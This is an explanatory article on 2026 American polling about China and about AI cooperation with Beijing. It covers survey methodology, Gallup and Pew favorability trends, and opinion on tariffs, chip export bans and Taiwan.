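# American public opinion on China and on AI agreements with Beijing

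## How polls measure opinion on China and on AI

Most Americans have an unfavorable opinion of China, and most also tell pollsters that they want the United States to work with China against the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In March 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization in Washington, found that 71% of adults viewed China unfavorably (Silver and Clancy 2026, *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*). In September 2026, the polling company YouGov interviewed 1,000 registered voters, and 79% said that working with China on catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism serves American national security, according to *民意反差*, a Chinese-language news report by Yu Donghui (余東暉). Two nonprofits paid for the YouGov survey: the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological dangers,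 and ReThink Media, which helps advocacy groups with their press work.

The two figures, which seem to contradict each other, come from different populations, types of panel and types of question. Each of these differences can change a result by several points or by several dozen.

### Who answers

Pew's figure describes all adults in the United States, while NTI's describes registered voters. Some pollsters interview only likely voters, the people they expect to vote in the next election. Voters are older on average than the adult population, and older Americans view China less favorably. Silver and Clancy found that 19% of adults aged 50 and over had a favorable opinion of it, against 34% of those under 50. A sample of registered voters should therefore be, if anything, a little less favorable toward China than a sample of adults, so the choice of population probably does not explain NTI's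 high number.

Pollsters also differ in how they find respondents. Pew uses a probability panel, a standing group of people it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. YouGov uses an opt-in panel of volunteers and, for each survey, selects a sample of them that is meant to be representative (YouGov 2026). Other firms sell access to volunteers in bulk. One such firm, Cint Exchange, supplied the 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey on AI regulation.

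No sample matches the country exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If too few people without a college degree take part, each of their answers counts for more than one. For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults and weighted them by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting corrects only for the traits used. People who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age, education and politics. Weighting on those traits would not remove that difference, which could matter a good deal in a poll about AI.

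### The margin of error

The margin of error expresses how far a result may stray from the truth because the pollster interviewed a sample and not everyone. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of respondents who give an answer and n is the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence: if a pollster drew a great many random samples, about 95 in every 100 would land within the margin of the true share. The margin is widest when p is one half, and pollsters usually report that widest value for the whole survey. With n = 1,000 it is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

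Margins of error are larger for subgroups. A national poll of 1,000 people may include about 300 Republicans, and for them the same formula gives a margin of 5.7 points. The margin for the gap between 300 Republicans and 300 Democrats is about 8 points, because both figures are uncertain. Many of the party differences reported in press releases are smaller than that. Some pollsters also ask only part of their sample a given question to save time. In February 2026, AP-NORC (2026), a polling center of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 544 people, half its sample, whether China was an ally or an enemy. The formula gives a margin of 4.2 points for a group of that size.

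Weighting widens the margin of error because it makes the result depend more on some respondents than on others. Suppose a group makes up three-quarters of the population but only half of a sample of 1,000. Each of its 500 members must count as 1.5 people, and each of the other 500 as half a person. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that measure, this sample is only as precise as a random sample of 800, and the margin grows from 3.1 to 3.5 points. Real polls show the same effect. The AI Policy Institute reports ±4.2 points where the simple formula gives 3.1, and CBS News reports ±2.5 where it gives 2.2. If weighting accounts for the whole difference, the AI Policy Institute's sample of 1,007 volunteers is about as precise as a random sample of 540.

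Even the corrected margin of error is only approximate for an opt-in panel, because the formula assumes random selection and the panel's members volunteered. No margin of error accounts for bad wording either. A poll that asked every adult in the country a loaded question would have no sampling error, but its result would still be misleading.

### Kinds of question

Pew's favorability question reads "Do you have a favorable or unfavorable opinion of...? China", with "very" and "somewhat" options on each side, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026). It measures a general attitude and mentions no policy. A feeling thermometer also measures general attitude, using a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), and pollsters report the average. An average of 40 can come from a public that is mildly cool throughout, or from one in which 60% answer 0 and 40% answer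 100. Some questions ask respondents to choose a label for China. Pew offers partner, competitor and enemy. A survey by the public broadcaster NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the pollster Ipsos, reported in WKNO's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026), offered ally, strategic partner, rival and adversary. "Competitor" and "rival" differ slightly in meaning, so results from the two lists are not directly comparable.

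Most policy questions are either support-or-oppose questions, in which respondents judge a single proposal, or forced choices, in which they pick between two or more statements. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025), for example, asked respondents to choose either cooperation and engagement with China or limiting its rise. A trade-off question is a forced choice that states a drawback of each option. Gallup came close to this when it offered respondents the fastest possible development of AI "even if it means reducing rules for AI safety and data security." Only 9% took that option, and 11% were unsure.

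Forced choices are often more informative than support-or-oppose questions because policy usually involves giving something up, but the results depend on the alternative offered. In a survey of likely voters, the AI Policy Institute paired an identically worded ban on local data centers, the buildings that house AI hardware, with two different alternatives. The ban drew 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules and 38% when it was data centers with safety rules. That 19-point drop is more than four times the survey's margin of error and came entirely from changing the alternative.

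### Common faults

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever statement a question puts forward. If 70% of one half of a sample agreed that "the United States should negotiate with China on AI", and 45% of the other half agreed that "the United States should refuse to negotiate with China on AI", the shares would add up to 115%, so at least some people would agree with whichever statement they heard. The AI Policy Institute's survey may show some acquiescence. Its three agree-or-disagree statements on keeping AI under human control drew 82% to 86% support, while its eight questions on federal oversight in other formats drew 59% to 78%. But human control may simply be more popular than federal oversight, and pollsters could distinguish the two explanations only by testing a reversed statement.

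When a poll offers no "not sure" option, people without a view are counted as having one. If 35% of the public support an AI treaty, 25% oppose it and 40% have never thought about it, a poll offering only "support" and "oppose" would show 55% in favor, assuming the undecided split evenly. Two surveys about Xi Jinping, China's president, show how large the effect might be. In March 2026, 71% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in him, 11% had never heard of him and 1% gave no answer. Two months later, in YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), only 44% of adult citizens had an unfavorable opinion of him and 16% a favorable one, which leaves about 40% with no opinion. Confidence and favorability are different questions, but the gap in undecided answers is still large enough to matter.

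The interview method matters for the same reason. Pew used to ask about China by telephone, where interviewers accept "don't know" as an answer, and in 2005 the share who gave that answer or refused to answer reached 22%. Online, that share has stayed at 2% or 3%. In the spring of 2020 Pew used both methods, and 66% of respondents viewed China unfavorably by phone, compared with 79% online. Pew advises caution in comparing the two series, and treating them as one continuous trend exaggerates the fall in China's standing around 2020.

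Some poll questions combine two proposals, such as "Should the United States adopt strict AI safety rules and sign a treaty with China?" A person who wants the rules but not the treaty cannot answer accurately, and a "yes" from that person will count as support for the treaty. Other questions mention the danger of racing but no risk of cooperating, such as "Should America work with China to prevent an AI disaster, or race ahead whatever the danger?" A fairer version would add that China might cheat or catch up if the United States cooperates.

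What comes just before a question can also shift the answer. In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, asked voters whether policy should let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, then raised the prospect of China leading the world in AI and asked again. Support rose by 14 points, to 33%, but half of voters still preferred limits on AI development.

### Commissioned polls

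Organizations with a position on the issue pay for much of the polling on AI and China, and they usually word the questions. NTI, for example, wants to reduce nuclear and biological risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, surveyed Republican voters and announced the results under the title *Poll Finds Republicans Want Trump to Negotiate with China on AI*, by Rocco. Such groups can usually influence results without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask, which alternatives to offer and which number to put in the headline. A notice on NTI's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reports that 85% of voters support working with China on AI risks, but those voters were choosing between two options, and the one they chose also included managing AI risks responsibly.

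A reader can check a commissioned poll using the full wording of each question, the toplines (the table of answers from the whole sample), the interview dates, and the sponsor's name. The AI Policy Institute published all of these for its June survey, along with breakdowns by group. Readers can therefore test the institute's claim that it paired each option with its strongest objection. Mandatory safety standards won 78% to 8% against no regulation, a position with few defenders. Required government review of new models beat voluntary review by a much smaller margin, 65% to 22%.

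### What an AI agreement with China can mean

Poll questions about "working with China" often don't specify what the work would involve, which could be anything from a telephone line to a treaty that stops companies from building things. The most limited form is an exchange of information. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for Washington, described plans for a direct channel for serious incidents and for sharing methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A joint statement of principle goes a little further. Ten days later, Bessent said that both presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any major military action involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent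 says* (2026).

Shared safety rules would be a larger commitment. For example, both countries might agree not to release a model that can help someone build a biological weapon. Verification starts to matter at this level, because each side needs a way to check that the other is keeping its word. A treaty with an enforcing body is a larger commitment still. University of Maryland researchers gave respondents arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, to be enforced by an international agency, and 74% then favored it. An earlier survey from the same university, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that voters favored an international agency to regulate large AI projects. Both proposals were international rather than agreements with Beijing alone. The largest commitment would be a binding treaty that caps or halts the development of more powerful AI.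 It would probably require inspectors in data centers or a count of advanced chips.

So far the two governments have reached only agreements near the less demanding end of this range. A respondent who wants to "cooperate" may have any kind of agreement in the range in mind.

### The events of 2026

The polls of 2026 fall before, between and after a series of meetings between Xi and President Donald Trump:

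- **12 May:** Trump leaves for a summit in Beijing, his first visit there in his second term.
- **20–23 September:** Trade negotiators meet in New York and Washington and hold a first session of an AI dialogue, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.
- **23–25 September:** Xi makes a state visit to the United States. On the last day the White House announces the dialogue and the incident channel, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports.
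- **3 November:** The midterm elections bring losses for Trump's Republican Party.
- **19 November:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year by the count of The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They expect to meet again in Miami in December.

The dialogue's second session was due by the end of November. On 21 November, United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date.

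Pew conducted its interviews in March, before all of this. YouGov finished interviewing for NTI's poll on 14 September, eleven days before the White House announcement. The 79% were therefore endorsing the idea of cooperation, when there was no AI dialogue to judge.

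## How favorably Americans view China

In most years since 1979, more Americans have disliked China than liked it. Opinion was at its worst from 2020 to 2024. Most Americans still view China negatively, but their opinion has improved every year since 2023.

### The Gallup and Pew series

The longest record is in the trend tables of the polling company Gallup. In September 1979, the year Washington and Beijing opened diplomatic relations, 64% of Americans had a favorable opinion of China. That share fell to 38% by 1985, then reached 72% in early 1989, still the highest on record. That June the Chinese army killed pro-democracy protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and by August only 34% of Americans had a favorable opinion. The figure stayed between 33% and 44% for the rest of the century and between 41% and 50% from 2001 to 2017.

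The share of Americans who view China favorably reached 53% in February 2018, the highest since the Tiananmen killings. Five years later it was 15%, the lowest Gallup has recorded. Gallup's *Americans' Views of Canada, Great Britain Drop to New Lows* (2026) reports that it had risen to 34% by February 2026. China has regained half of the 38 points it lost after 2018, and its favorability is the same as it was two months after the Tiananmen killings. The 61% of Americans who now view China unfavorably exceed every unfavorable rating Gallup recorded before 2020.

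The share of Americans with a favorable view of China rose from 14% in 2023, the lowest since Pew's series began in 2005, to 21% in 2025 and 27% in March 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026). The unfavorable share fell from 83% to 71% between 2023 and 2026. In the table, Pew's figures for 2018 and 2019 come from telephone interviews, and the later ones come from its online panel.

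| Year | Gallup: favorable | Gallup: unfavorable | Pew: favorable | Pew: unfavorable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 53% | 45% | 38% (phone) | 48% (phone) |
| 2019 | 41% | 57% | 26% (phone) | 60% (phone) |
| 2020 | 33% | 67% | 19% | 79% |
| 2021 | 20% | 79% | 21% | 77% |
| 2022 | 20% | 79% | 16% | 82% |
| 2023 | 15% | 84% | 14% | 83% |
| 2024 | 20% | 77% | 16% | 81% |
| 2025 | 29% | 67% | 21% | 77% |
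| 2026 | 34% | 61% | 27% | 71% |

In 2026 Gallup's favorable share was 7 points higher than Pew's, and its unfavorable share was 10 points lower. The interview method probably explains part of this. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 adults by telephone in 2024, according to South China Morning Post's *About 40% of Americans see China as top US enemy*, and probably still uses the telephone. When Pew compared phone and online surveys in 2020, the favorable share was 27% by phone and 19% online, a gap about as large as the one between Gallup's and Pew's favorable shares in 2026.

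The lack of a "don't know" option in online surveys can explain why more people give unfavorable answers there. If it affected the favorable share at all, it would raise that too, so the lower favorable share online must have another cause. Some people may soften their opinion when they speak to a live interviewer, a possibility that Pew Research Center's *What different survey modes and question types can tell us* (2021) also raises.

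The interview method can't fully explain the gap, though. Pew was already polling online from 2021 to 2024, when the two pollsters' favorable figures were never more than 4 points apart. The answer options also differ. Gallup offers "mostly unfavorable" where Pew offers "somewhat unfavorable", which people with a mild dislike of China may find easier to choose. Timing probably matters less. The American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 fell between that year's Gallup and Pew interviews, but the gap was also 8 points in 2025, when no comparable event separated the two polls.

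None of this affects the direction of the trend. Each pollster has asked much the same question since 2020, and both series reached their low in 2023 and then rose three years in a row.

As favorable opinion of China rose, strong dislike fell sharply. Between 2023 and 2026, the share with a "very unfavorable" opinion fell from 45% to 24% in Gallup's polls and from 44% to 29% in Pew's. The share with a mildly unfavorable opinion hardly changed in either. Some people probably moved from strong to mild dislike while a similar number moved from mild dislike to a favorable opinion, since few are likely to have gone straight from strong dislike to approval in three years.

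### Ratings with a neutral option

Pew's favorability question has no middle option, so people with neutral views of China have to pick a side or skip the question. A feeling thermometer, which runs from 0 to 100, lets them answer 50. In a survey of 1,168 adults on 14–20 September 2026, China's average rating was 37, up from 28 in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (2026). In the 2026 survey, 54% gave a cold rating (below 50), 27% answered exactly 50 and 19% gave a warm rating.

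Far fewer Americans are negative about China on the thermometer (54%) than on the favorability question (71%). Opinion may have improved between March and September, but the type of question clearly affects the answers. When Pew split a sample between the two questions in 2021, 76% of those asked the favorability question viewed China unfavorably, while 67% of those asked the thermometer question felt cold toward it.

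Some people may answer 50 because it takes less thought than deciding how they feel. Others may know little about China, although when Pew asked the neutral group in 2021 what came to mind about the country, only 6% wrote that they didn't know much. Many mentioned its economy, its government or its relationship with the United States. People who answer 50 therefore often seem to have heard plenty about China and to have mixed feelings, or none, about it.

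Americans' thermometer ratings of China also remain colder than before the pandemic. The share giving a cold rating rose from 46% in 2018 to 68% in 2021, then fell to 54%. The share giving a very cold rating, below 25, rose from 23% to 47% and has since fallen to 34%.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organization that polls on foreign policy, also uses a thermometer. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura 2026) reports an average of 39 in July 2026, the highest since 2020. The Council's lowest average, 26, came in August 2024, a year after the low in the Gallup and Pew series. The share of Americans who see China's territorial ambitions as a critical threat fell from 52% in 2022 to 41%.

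### Competitor, enemy, greatest enemy

Someone can dislike China without considering it an enemy. In January 2026, Pew asked whether China was a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States, and 10% said partner, 60% competitor and 28% enemy. The share saying "enemy" was down from 42% in 2024, while "competitor" had gained 10 points and "partner" 4.

The share of Americans who call China an enemy doesn't always move with favorability. It dropped from 35% to 25% between January and March 2022, according to Silver and Clancy, although China's favorability was lower that spring than a year earlier. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February, and China may have looked less like an enemy by comparison. A year later the share was 38%. The 28% of January 2026 is low for recent years but higher than the March 2022 figure.

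Gallup asks people, in an open-ended question, to name the one country they consider the greatest enemy of the United States. China was named by 11% in 2018 and 22% in February 2020. The share jumped to 45% in 2021 and reached 50% in 2023, before dropping to 41% in 2024. Because each person names a single country, China's share can fall when another country looks more dangerous. That probably happened in 2024. Mentions of Iran rose by 7 points during a year of news about its support for Yemen's Houthi rebels, according to Gallup's *Americans Still See China as Nation's Top Foe, Russia Second*.

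Gallup's trend table for this question stops at 2024. Pew asks a similar open-ended question about the greatest threat to the country, and the share naming China fell from 50% in 2023 to 42% in 2025, according to Radio Free Asia's *Americans dislike China slightly less, survey finds* (2025). The two questions aren't interchangeable, but Pew's result suggests that the decline in Gallup's figure was not a one-year dip.

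In March 2026, only 17% of Americans had confidence in Chinese President Xi Jinping to do the right thing in world affairs, up from 8% in 2023. Pew's figures from before 2023, such as 16% in 2022, are not comparable because Pew began offering "never heard of this person" as an answer in 2023, and 13% chose it that year. People who had previously guessed may account for part of the apparent drop between 2022 and 2023.

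### What the Beijing summit changed

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 cannot have caused the recovery in the Gallup and Pew favorability series, because both pollsters had finished the year's interviews for those series by the end of March. The Chicago Council's July average and Pew's September average came after the visit, but the Chicago Council compares its average with one from 2024 and Pew with one from 2021, so the change could have happened at any point in between.

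The polls taken closest to the summit come from pollster Scott Rasmussen's Napolitan News Service, which surveys 1,000 registered voters online at a time. RMG Research conducts the interviews. In March 2026, 61% of voters called China an enemy of the United States (Napolitan News Service, 2026). The figure was 47% on 11–12 May and 45% on 18–19 May. The summit does not explain most of this 16-point drop, because 14 points of it came before Trump arrived in China on 13 May (Schifrin, 2026, *Trump arrives in China for talks on trade, Taiwan, Iran war*).

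The news in the weeks before the trip was mixed, although anticipation of the trip might have softened voters' views of China. The State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and the Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

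The results for other countries suggest that the survey of 11–12 May was unusual. The share calling Russia an enemy had also dropped since March, from 73% to 56%, and the share calling Israel an ally from 58% to 33%, according to Napolitan News Service (2026). The share calling Iran an enemy fell from 72% in January to 56% in this survey, although the United States had gone to war with Iran in the meantime, and was 85% nine days later.

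Opinion of a wartime enemy is unlikely to rise and fall that much in so short a time. The list of countries may have affected the ratings, since voters rated China alongside ten others, including Britain and France, in March, but alongside only Israel, Iran and Russia in the survey of 11–12 May. The sample may also have been unusual. Whatever the cause, it probably lowered China's figure as well.

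The 45% from the 18–19 May survey has a different problem because the survey left out "neither" as an answer, and 36% of voters said they were not sure, twice the share of the week before. The only earlier survey in the series with the same options was in August 2022, according to Napolitan News Service (2026). Between the two surveys, the share of voters calling China an enemy fell from 55% to 45%, and the share calling it an ally rose from 14% to 19%.

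The 20–21 May survey again offered "neither" as an answer, and 50% of voters called China an enemy and 17% an ally, according to Napolitan News Service's *50% Call China an Enemy of the U.S.* (2026). The enemy share was 3 points higher than on 11–12 May, just before the summit, which is within the margin of error. The ally share was 6 points higher. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a change that large, because the margin for the difference between two samples of this size is about 3 points. The ally share had also been 11% in January and March, so the pre-summit ally figure does not look unusual.

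At most, then, the summit slightly raised the number of voters who see China as an ally. It doesn't seem to have reduced the number who see it as an enemy. The rise could also have another cause, and it may not have lasted. When President Bill Clinton visited China in the summer of 1998, favorability in Gallup polls rose from 39% before the trip to 44% after it, but it was back at 39% by the following February.

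### Explanations for the fall

Most published explanations of these trends are commentary, and few pollsters have tested any of them. The dates of the polls can still rule out some explanations and limit how much of the change others could account for.

Favorable views of China began to fall during the first trade war, which started when Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. Gallup's favorable share dropped by 12 points between February 2018 and February 2019, then by 8 more in the following year. Pew's telephone polls show the same 12-point drop from 2018 to 2019. In June 2018, 62% of Americans already called China's trade policy unfair. Yet in early July, as the first large tariffs took effect, 55% still described China as an ally or as friendly, and only 12% as an enemy. The timing is consistent with the trade war lowering favorability, but its effect can't be separated from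 that of the Hong Kong protests and the news of mass detentions of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which came in the same period.

Americans' views of China began to worsen before Covid-19 spread widely in the United States. By 16 February 2020, when Gallup finished that year's interviews, favorability had already fallen 20 points, and it would fall another 18 by 2023. The pandemic probably explains much of the 13-point drop between February 2020 and February 2021. In Pew's telephone polls, the share with an unfavorable view rose from 66% in the spring of 2020 to 73% that summer.

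The Chinese balloon that drifted across the country in early February 2023 can explain little of the decline in favorable views of China. Gallup, which was interviewing at the time, found the share of Americans with a favorable view down 5 points from a year before, and Pew found a drop of only 2 points the following month. Even those drops may have had other causes, since Gallup also mentioned concern about China's alleged support for Russia in Ukraine and about the origin of Covid-19 in its commentary that year.

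The best evidence on why opinions changed comes from 1,897 adults whom Pew Research Center asked about China in both March 2020 and March 2022. About 26% became more negative, 17% became more positive, and 53% gave the same answer both times, according to Pew's *Some Americans’ views of China turned more negative after 2020*. The national figure barely moved over those two years, even though many people had changed their views in one direction or the other.

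Pew then used fixed effects regression, which compares each person's later answers with their earlier ones. Traits that stay the same, such as upbringing or place of birth, therefore cannot distort the result. People who grew more concerned about China's human rights record, or who came to see its power as a greater threat, tended to turn against the country. But the method can't show which attitude changed first. Someone who comes to dislike China for an unrelated reason may then judge its human rights record more harshly too. The study also doesn't cover the steep drop before 2020 or the recovery.

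### Explanations for the recovery

Much of the recovery came before the events that commentators most often cite. By mid-February 2025, less than four weeks after Trump returned to office, Gallup had recorded 14 of the 19 points that China has regained. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of Americans Support Several* (2025) reports interviews on 24–30 March, by which time Pew had recorded 7 of the 13 points regained in its own polling. Trump imposed triple-digit tariffs on China in April.

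Fading memories of the pandemic fit these dates better, since they would account for a gradual improvement that began in 2023 without any friendly act from Beijing. Toyo Keizai's *米中首脳会談でトランプが習近平を温かく歓迎* (2026), a Japanese news article, lists this among experts' explanations but notes that the polls do not identify reasons for the change. Gallup's latest figure, 34%, is also almost the same as the 33% of February 2020, so Americans now rate China about as favorably as they did just before the pandemic, though much less favorably than before the trade war. The match could be a coincidence. Pew's online figure had returned to its March 2020 level by 2025 and has since passed it.

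Disapproval of American foreign policy may explain some of the more recent gains. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Now Say U.S. Foreign Policy Ignores the Interests of Other* (2026) reports that most respondents to the survey that measured China's favorability also said American foreign policy ignores other countries' interests. Democrats, who are the most critical of that policy, account for most of the past year's rise in favorability.

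Polls abroad show a similar pattern. In 25 of 36 countries and territories, more people now view China favorably than the United States, and Michigan Public's *China and Xi favored over U.S. and Trump in many nations* (2026) attributes the change partly to tensions between the Trump administration and American allies. The survey is Pew's, published by Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*

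This evidence is circumstantial. A proper test would follow the same people over time, as Pew did from 2020 to 2022, and check whether those who grew more critical of American policy were the ones who came to view China more favorably. Disapproval of Trump also can't easily explain why Republicans are more favorable toward China than in 2023.

Tariffs alone don't easily explain American opinion of China, which worsened during the first trade war and improved during the second. Perhaps more Americans blamed Beijing for the first and Trump for the second. Gallup observes that ratings of foreign countries often follow relations between governments. If so, opinion should have dropped after the tariffs of April 2025 and recovered once Trump backed off in October, a retreat described in Citizen Digital's *Trump's fiery China allegations may threaten superpower truce* (2026). Polls taken once a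 year, in February or March, would have missed both changes.

*Are Americans really warming to China?*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, argues that Americans have grown tired of the burdens of confrontation but have not grown fonder of Beijing. Feeling-thermometer polls offer some support, as neutral ratings have risen almost as much as warm ones since 2021. Pollsters would have to ask about those burdens directly to show whether fatigue explains the change.

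One explanation for Americans' changing views of China is Chinese apps and culture. In *As Trump attacks friends and foes, Americans are changing their minds*, a CNN report, Yeung points to the Labubu dolls that sold around the world and to "Chinamaxxing", a trend in which people film themselves adopting Chinese habits such as drinking hot water. She also cites the hundreds of thousands of Americans who joined the Chinese app RedNote in 2025, when they feared the government would ban TikTok.

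In Pew's thermometer data, younger and older Americans have warmed to China by similar amounts since 2021, and the gap between them has stayed at around 10 points for a decade. If the crazes that Yeung describes were the main cause, younger Americans should have warmed much more than older ones. Opinion had also begun to improve by early 2024, before any of those crazes. They may have added to the rise among people who use these apps, but polls that don't measure app use can't show it.

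## What Americans want the United States to do about China

Many Americans dislike China but want their government to work with it. The Chicago Council's respondents still rated China coolly in July 2026, yet 57% said the United States should cooperate with China, and 40% said it should limit China's power, according to Kafura. Most Americans also want to keep China from getting advanced technology, which could matter a great deal for an AI agreement.

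### Cooperation or limits

In 2006, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs first asked Americans whether the United States should undertake "friendly cooperation and engagement with China" or actively work to limit the growth of China's power. The Council's *Survey* (2026) reports that support for cooperation in earlier years was generally above 60% among Republicans, Democrats and independents. By 2024, it had fallen to 40% of all adults. The Council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports a rebound to 53% in July 2025, the first majority since 2019, with 44% in favor of limiting China's power.

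The 13-point rise in 2025 is far too large to be sampling error, since the Council interviewed 2,148 people and reports a margin of error of 2.2 points. The further 4-point rise in 2026 would be just outside the margin of error for a change between two surveys if that year's sample was as large. The Council suggests that the 2025 rise came partly from a backlash against tariffs and partly from Democrats' discomfort with Trump's way of competing with China.

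The size of the majority depends on the question offering only two options. In 2025 the Council also asked a version with a third option, a combination of cooperating when appropriate and limiting China's power when appropriate. Smeltz and Dong report in *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* that 60% chose the combination, while 18% wanted only cooperation and 18% only limits. If similar people answered both versions, about two-thirds of those who picked cooperation from two options would have preferred the combination, and so would about three-fifths of those who picked limits. The two-option question therefore shows which way people lean. Much of the rise since 2024 may have come from people who already wanted both policies and now put more weight on cooperation.

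### Closer relations

Fewer people ask for closer relations when a poll gives them more ways to avoid taking a side. In May 2026, 35% of adult citizens told YouGov that the United States should seek a closer relationship with China, 15% wanted a more distant one, 22% wanted no change and 29% were not sure. Three years earlier, 33% had wanted more distance. In the 2026 survey, 54% called China unfriendly or an enemy. Since only 15% wanted more distance, at least 39% of adult citizens considered China unfriendly or an enemy but did not say they wanted a more distant relationship.

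American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants the United States to decouple its economy from China's, got a similar result just before the Beijing summit. It had YouGov ask 1,000 registered voters what Trump should do there. 66% wanted a deal to increase economic cooperation, and 12% wanted a hard line that would separate the two economies further (American Compass, 2026). The think tank classed 39% of the voters as "China hawks" because they saw China as a rival or adversary, opposed Chinese investment and opposed at least some chip exports. The hawks also preferred a deal, by 55% to 24%. The question had no option for leaving relations as they were, and a "deal" may sound more appealing than a "hard line". But American Compass is unlikely to have worded the question to produce this result, because it runs against the think tank's own position.

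A June 2025 survey by the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans that promotes constructive US-China relations, also found broad support for cooperation. The question covered "diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries", according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). That phrase could include almost anything, so the result is weak evidence of support for any particular policy.

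People can want cooperation with China without thinking that Washington is too harsh. The Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) covered 1,254 adults between 26 May and 3 June, soon after the summit. Only 12% called the government's China policy too tough, while 44% called it about right, according to 聯合新聞網's *民調：3分之2美國受訪者認為 台灣安全攸關美國安全與繁榮*, a Chinese-language news report. By then the policy included a friendly summit, so some of those who called it about right may have been endorsing engagement.

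### Trade and tariffs

The Council has asked several questions about specific policies more than once. Support for the tougher option has fallen on each, and only the high-tech ban still has majority support.

| Policy | Earlier support | Support in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise tariffs on Chinese goods | 55% (2024) | 38% (March) |
| Cut trade significantly, even at a cost to consumers | 57% (2021) | 34% (March) |
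| Use US troops if China invades Taiwan | 52% (2021) | 38% (July) |
| Ban sales of sensitive high-tech products to China | at least 75% (2024, inferred from party figures) | 69% (March) |

Americans seem to care more about what tariffs cost them than about the damage to China. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026), 72% of adults said the tariffs had been bad for the Chinese economy, and 76% said the same of the cost of living in the United States. Montanaro (2026), in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran*, reports that 58% opposed raising them.

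The question about cutting trade mentions higher costs for consumers, which probably lowers support. But it also mentioned them in 2021, when 57% supported cutting trade. Between the two polls, Americans lived through several years of high inflation and a second round of tariffs, and either could have made them less willing to accept higher prices.

Most of YouGov's respondents (55%) also said that trade with the United States makes China better off, while 5% said it makes China worse off. Asked about the effect on the United States, 48% said trade with China makes the country better off and 14% said worse off. Many Americans therefore accept an exchange that benefits both countries, at least when the goods are ordinary.

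### Chips and other technology

High technology is the clearest exception. Most Americans (69%), including a majority of every party, would ban American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China* (Jin and Kafura, 2026) finds the youngest adults almost evenly split, however. In 2024 at least 75% of each party group supported the ban, so national support must have been around that level or higher. Support dropped to 68% in 2025 and has hardly changed since.

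The phrase "sensitive high-tech products" is vague, and "sensitive" already suggests a danger. American Compass asked specifically about AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Respondents first read one argument for selling the chips to China and one for prohibiting sales, then chose between them. Next, they read an argument for and an argument against a compromise, selling only chips a year or two behind the best, and could switch to it. In the end, 58% wanted to prohibit all sales, 33% would sell only the less advanced chips, and 9% would sell the most advanced.

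American Compass campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Its questions gave arguments for both sides, but their design could still have raised the 58%. Respondents first heard about the compromise after committing to an answer, and people may be reluctant to change their minds so soon. They also had no "not sure" option. The design is less likely to explain why only 9% would sell the best chips, because the other 91% had two different ways to reject such sales.

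The survey also asked whether China's private companies are separate from its military. Given two answers to choose from, 70% said the Communist Party controls both, "so anything we do that helps one can also help the other", and 30% said Americans can do business with the companies while avoiding the military. The question's introduction mentioned products and technologies "that could help China's military", which may have pushed some people toward the first answer.

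Government policy has been looser than public opinion. The Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chip to Chinese customers, but restrictions on the Chinese side had blocked those sales when the Council published its report in May.

### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island, and has not ruled out taking it by force. The Council's finding that 38% of Americans would use US troops to defend it comes from July 2026. Two other pollsters also find less support than before:

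- YouGov asked in May whether it was more important to take a strong stand so that China does not take Taiwan by force, or to maintain good relations with China. The answers were 34% for a strong stand and 36% for good relations. Three years earlier they had been 51% and 24%.
- The Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation and Institute, which favors a strong military, found 44% in November 2026 for committing US forces if China invaded, according to Daily Sabah's *Israel loses ground as US opposition to arms shipments surges* (2026). The figure had been 60% a year earlier.

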